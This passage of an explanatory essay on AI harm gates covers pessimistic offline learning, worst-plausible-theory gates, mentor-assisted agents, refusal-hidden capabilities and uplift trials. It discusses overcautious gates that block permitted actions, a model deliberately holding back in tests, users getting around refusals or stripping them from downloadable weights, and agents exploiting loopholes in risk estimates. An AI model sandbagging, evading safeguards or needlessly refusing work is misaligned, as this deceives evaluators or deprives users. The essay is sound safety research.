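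Training on a truthful judge's comparisons then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 runs had produced. More comparisons didn't correct the error, because the formula favours the wrong probabilities. Many of the outcomes that never occurred were hazards, so the model overestimated the danger. With the approval threshold unchanged, the share of pushes that the model wrongly held back rose from 1.7% to about 13%.

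A different formula, which accounted for how the judge made its decisions, avoided this distortion when applied to the same comparisons. Raising the approval threshold also removed the loss from needless refusals, but choosing the new threshold required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. Nearly half of the misplaced probability was on physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that had fallen below the table and was also resting on it. When the researchers excluded these, about 29 points still went to outcomes that never occurred, but the effect on decisions was small.

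The experiment used one small language model and one task, and the researchers didn't test whether the distortion could also hide danger. The example of the 100 files suggests it could. If only the loss of every file counts as a disaster, the predicted risk falls from 50% to 33%, and a gate could become too lenient. If any deletion counts as harm, the predicted risk rises from 50% to 67%, and the gate would become too strict.

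The finding doesn't undermine ReQueST, which uses observed behaviour to learn what happens and people's labels only to learn whether what happens is good or bad. The danger comes from using people's comparisons in place of observed frequencies. This is less of a problem for reward models because nobody needs to read their scores as probabilities, although they can still misjudge unfamiliar behaviour.

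### What a refusal hides

A chatbot's refusal is another form of censoring. If someone asks for help with a dangerous project and the model refuses, nobody learns whether the model could have given useful help or what the person would have done with it. A model may refuse in the same words however much it knows about the subject, so an evaluator who counts every refusal as a failure to do the task could conclude that a highly capable model is harmless. That would be a serious mistake if a user later found a way around the refusals, or if someone removed them from a model whose weights anyone can download.

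Testers can find out what a model can do by running a version without the usual safeguards in a sealed environment. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The normal versions might have refused the task, which would have hidden this ability.

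The test left out much that affects real harm. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The test also couldn't measure how many people would attempt such an attack or how often normal safeguards would stop them. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which describes an automated system for testing agents, says simulated environments can't fully reproduce ambiguous situations, unreliable tools or the pressure to finish a task at the expense of safety. It recommends moving in stages from simulation to test copies of real applications, then to limited real work in which a person approves any consequential action.

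A failure in such a test is weaker evidence than a success, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more time, or might have held back deliberately. The test environment also has to be properly sealed, unlike the one in the July 2026 exercise with Claude Mythos 5.

Even if a model can give dangerous help, the harm depends on how much that help adds to what people could do anyway. For one person who attempts a harmful project, the expected extra harm is

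(P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)) × damage if the project succeeds.

Researchers can estimate the difference in brackets with a randomised trial. They give one group an AI model and the other only ordinary resources such as the internet, then have both attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Few people in either group completed the main series of tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

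A trial of this size could easily miss an important effect. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The models in the trial were also much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. The participants were law-abiding novices with limited time, whereas a determined group might have more skill and money, and years to keep trying.

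In these tests, researchers can observe whether a model breaks into a simulated network or whether a volunteer completes a harmless laboratory task, but they have to estimate how many people would be hurt if someone used the same abilities in an attack. That estimate depends on how victims, defenders and emergency services would respond.

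## How should a system act where harm cannot be observed?

Simulations and sealed tests may not show how much harm an action would do, but an agent or its gate still has to decide whether to go ahead. One cautious approach is to assume the worst that the evidence allows. Another is to let the agent ask someone who knows a safe way to proceed.

### Pessimism about thinly recorded actions

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) show that the obvious method, choosing the action with the highest average score in the records, can go wrong. Suppose the best action always scores 0.5, while every other action scores 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a poor action appears only once in the records and happened to score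 1, it has the highest average and the system chooses it. They prove that on a scale from 0 to 1, this method can score almost 0.3 less than the best action on average, even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the records.

Pessimism means scoring each action by the low end of the range that the records allow. The system chooses the action a with the highest value of

r̂(a) − b(a), where b(a) = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N(a))).

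Here r̂(a) is the action's average score, N(a) is the number of times it appears in the records, and K is the number of possible actions. The penalty b(a) shrinks as records accumulate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action's true average is within b(a) of its recorded average. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

Suppose an agent needs to free some disk space and has three options, with δ set at 5%.

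| Option | Times tried | Average score | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Clear the cache | 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Delete old backups | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Going by averages, the agent would clear the cache. Going by pessimistic scores, it compresses the logs.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a short proof of why choosing the action with the highest pessimistic score works. If every action's pessimistic score is below its true value, the chosen action is worth at least its own pessimistic score, which is at least as high as the best action's. The system therefore loses at most the gap between the best action's true value and its pessimistic score, however uncertain it is about the other actions.

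The guarantee is only useful if the records include the best action often enough. If that action makes up at least 1/C of N records, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the loss is at most

2 × √(C × ln(2K/δ) / N)

with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. With 100,000 records, a tenth of them for the best action, the three-option agent would lose at most about 0.04, with 90% confidence. If only ten of the records were for the best action, there would be no useful guarantee. But the system would still do nearly as well as the best of the well-recorded actions.

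The penalty accounts for chance but not for hidden factors. For example, reviewers may have allowed only the deletions they knew to be safe. An overseer who suspects this could use the worst-case bounds described earlier as the low end of the range.

The scale also matters when some outcomes are disastrous. If 0 stands for a loss of $10 million and 1 for no loss, a penalty that is still 0.05 after 1,000 trials represents about $500,000, so ordinary differences between actions would hardly count.

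### Judging an action by the worst plausible theory

A gate can estimate harm using different theories of how the world works, instead of counting records. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule the one member who correctly predicts harm. The committee can't underestimate the danger if it uses the highest estimate of harm from any member.

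Some theories fit the evidence so badly that they shouldn't count. The gate therefore ranks theories by their probability given the evidence D. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how improbable a theory must be before the gate ignores it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

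α < δ × (the true theory's probability before any evidence),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, D, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, D, i) among the theories i that the gate keeps.

Here x is a proposed action and its circumstances, and the result holds for every action at every time.

Suppose an agent wants to run a project's clean-up script, and the gate blocks anything with an estimated chance of harm above 5%.

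| Theory of what the script does | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes only files the computer can regenerate | 90% | 1% |
| Sometimes deletes settings | 8% | 10% |
| Usually deletes source code | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 3.5%, so a gate that used the average would allow the script. With α at 5%, the gate keeps the first two theories, uses the higher of their two estimates, 10%, and blocks the script. With α at 0.5%, it keeps all three, uses the highest estimate, 90%, and also blocks the script. With α at 20%, it keeps only the first, uses its estimate of 1% and allows the script.

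If the three theories were equally likely before any evidence, setting α at 0.5% gives a guarantee of about 98.5%. Evidence can make the true theory look improbable only through bad luck, and the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Each theory starts at one third, and 0.5% is 1.5% of that, so there is at most a 1.5% chance that the true theory ever falls below 0.5% and drops out.

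Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, seeking high rewards, but any reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories of how the rewards worked. When α was near zero, the gate rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was near one, as the gate rejected few actions. At values in between, the gate did slightly better or slightly worse than one that used the average estimate. A 95% guarantee in this game would require α below about one in 20,000, which would probably make the agent almost useless.

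The experiment also showed a problem with limiting the risk of each action separately. Even a gate that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 93%.

The bound fails if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose the clean-up script also wipes a shared drive that none of the theories account for. Every theory could then give a low chance of harm, and more records of the script's ordinary effects wouldn't correct those estimates.

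Adding enough theories to make the list likely to include the true one makes the gate stricter, because each theory starts with a smaller probability. With a million equally likely theories, a 98.5% guarantee requires α to be below about one in 67 million. The gate then has to keep very far-fetched theories, and it blocks an action if any one of them predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

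*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that uses a model trained only to predict. The developers never reward the model for the consequences of its predictions, so that it has no reason to steer events. A guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm from an action with the odds if the system does nothing, and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. Comparing against inaction accounts for the harm that refusing can cause. But a limit on the ratio treats a rise from one in a million to two in a million much like a rise from 1% to 2%.

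The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would underestimate harm in a coordinated way:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The argument that both numbers are small is theoretical. Serious harm would require many matching errors, and nothing in training rewards them.

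The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. It measures safety relative to what the data support, and the paper leaves open whether the data reveal the relevant hazards, which is the crucial question for untried actions.

### Asking for help

An agent can also learn what is safe from someone who already knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent faces a series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the agent never sees it.

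The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs, so small risks add up. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. The researchers measure the agent's *regret*, which is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

Their main theorem applies when the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions. In that case, as the planned number of steps grows, the agent's regret (how much worse it does than the mentor) and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor both approach zero.

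The result relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*, which lets the agent carry knowledge from one situation to a similar one. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x. For any two situations x and x′,

|payoff of m(x) in x − payoff of m(x′) in x| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where L is a constant. If the situations are close together, copying what the mentor did in one is almost as safe in the other as doing what the mentor would do there.

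The agent keeps a set of rules that the mentor might be following and gives less weight to those that the mentor's answers contradict. It uses these weights to choose an action. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough situation, and if not, it asks the mentor.

No such agent can succeed unless there is some limit on how complicated the mentor's rule can be. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible situations into so many groups that the agent never asks about most of them. The agent can't learn about one group from an answer about another, so it has to guess about the rest. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long enough run a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would never cause one.

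A useful agent has to get its work done as well as avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) begin with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever, the other leads to low rewards forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. They prove that if an agent has a mentor and can generalise locally, its average reward can approach the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. Because the agent copies the mentor's actions closely, it tends to end up in situations as good as the mentor's.

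The agent may need help for a very long time. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 3% after a million steps when n is 1, but 53% when n is 10. With n at 10, it would take 10^44 steps to fall to 1%. These are worst-case limits, and the researchers expect that starting with records of past behaviour could improve them considerably.

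The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which the researchers call a major unsolved problem. In the earlier example of the old build files, an agent that compared only the wording of commands would miss the danger and wouldn't ask.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that combines pessimism with asking for help. Real rewards range from 0 to 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, trying anything new means risking a large loss for a small gain. If the agent expects a reward of 0.9 from carrying on as usual and L is 1,000, it would try a novel plan only if it put the chance of disaster below about one in 10,000. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or lower.

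Mentors also take control at random, less often over time, so that the agent can discover good strategies without experimenting by itself. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats every mentor almost all the time. They also prove that its own planning won't cause any event that a sufficiently short computer program could recognise, such as deleting a particular database, unless a mentor has caused it first. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that are complicated to describe. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly, and the true environment must be among those it considers possible.

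All these guarantees depend on how good the mentor is. Anthropic's testers allowed 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, and an agent that matched them would be no safer. A mentor's job is easier than the testers', though, because a mentor needs to know only one safe action rather than recognise every dangerous one.

### Does caution preserve ignorance?

A cautious system may never collect the data that would show its caution was unnecessary. In the disk-space example, clearing the cache would need about 39 perfect results to overtake compressing the logs. It has ten, and a pessimistic agent won't collect any more. If clearing the cache is actually better, the agent will keep making the wrong choice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pessimistic methods avoid poorly recorded actions even if their true value might be high. This avoidance is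 deliberate, but an overcautious gate that selects its own training data has the same problem unintentionally.

Judging actions by the worst plausible theory can have the same effect. Suppose two theories make identical predictions about every action the gate allows and disagree only about whether one blocked action is harmful. Evidence from the allowed actions then changes both theories' probabilities by the same factor, so the theory that predicts harm never becomes less likely relative to the other. If both theories count as plausible at the start, the gate may block that action forever.

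Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof that an agent guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in any possible environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including sequences that destroy the agent. A system that avoids some actions may therefore never learn the best behaviour.

Asking a mentor helps because it gives the agent knowledge from outside its own records. But the agent learns what the mentor does, not what would have happened if the mentor had acted differently. If the mentor needlessly avoids clearing the cache, the agent will too, and its regret will still be zero because regret is measured only against the mentor.

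Another option is to gather evidence safely. In the clean-up example, suppose the company runs the script 40 times on disposable copies of the project and nothing goes wrong. The probability of the second theory falls from 8% to about 0.2%, and that of the third becomes negligible. Even with α at 0.5%, the gate now keeps only the first theory, estimates a 1% chance of harm and allows the script. This works if the copies behave like the real project. The 40 runs would give no evidence against a theory that the script is safe on copies but dangerous on the original.

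Experience of minor harm could also teach caution about serious harm. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of someone who becomes more careful with food after a bad but survivable case of food poisoning. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning, which they leave for future work. If the possible damage is limited, a company can also let some blocked actions through at random.

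When harm would be irreversible, the best choice may be to leave an action untried and accept the loss of its possible benefits. Suppose a blocked command would save $100,000 over its lifetime if it were safe, and one trial would show whether it is. If a failed trial would cost at most $1,000, the trial is worthwhile as long as the command has more than about a 1% chance of being safe. If failure would destroy a database worth $100 million, the trial is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 0.1%. Showing by experiment that the risk is that low would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and any one of them could destroy the database.
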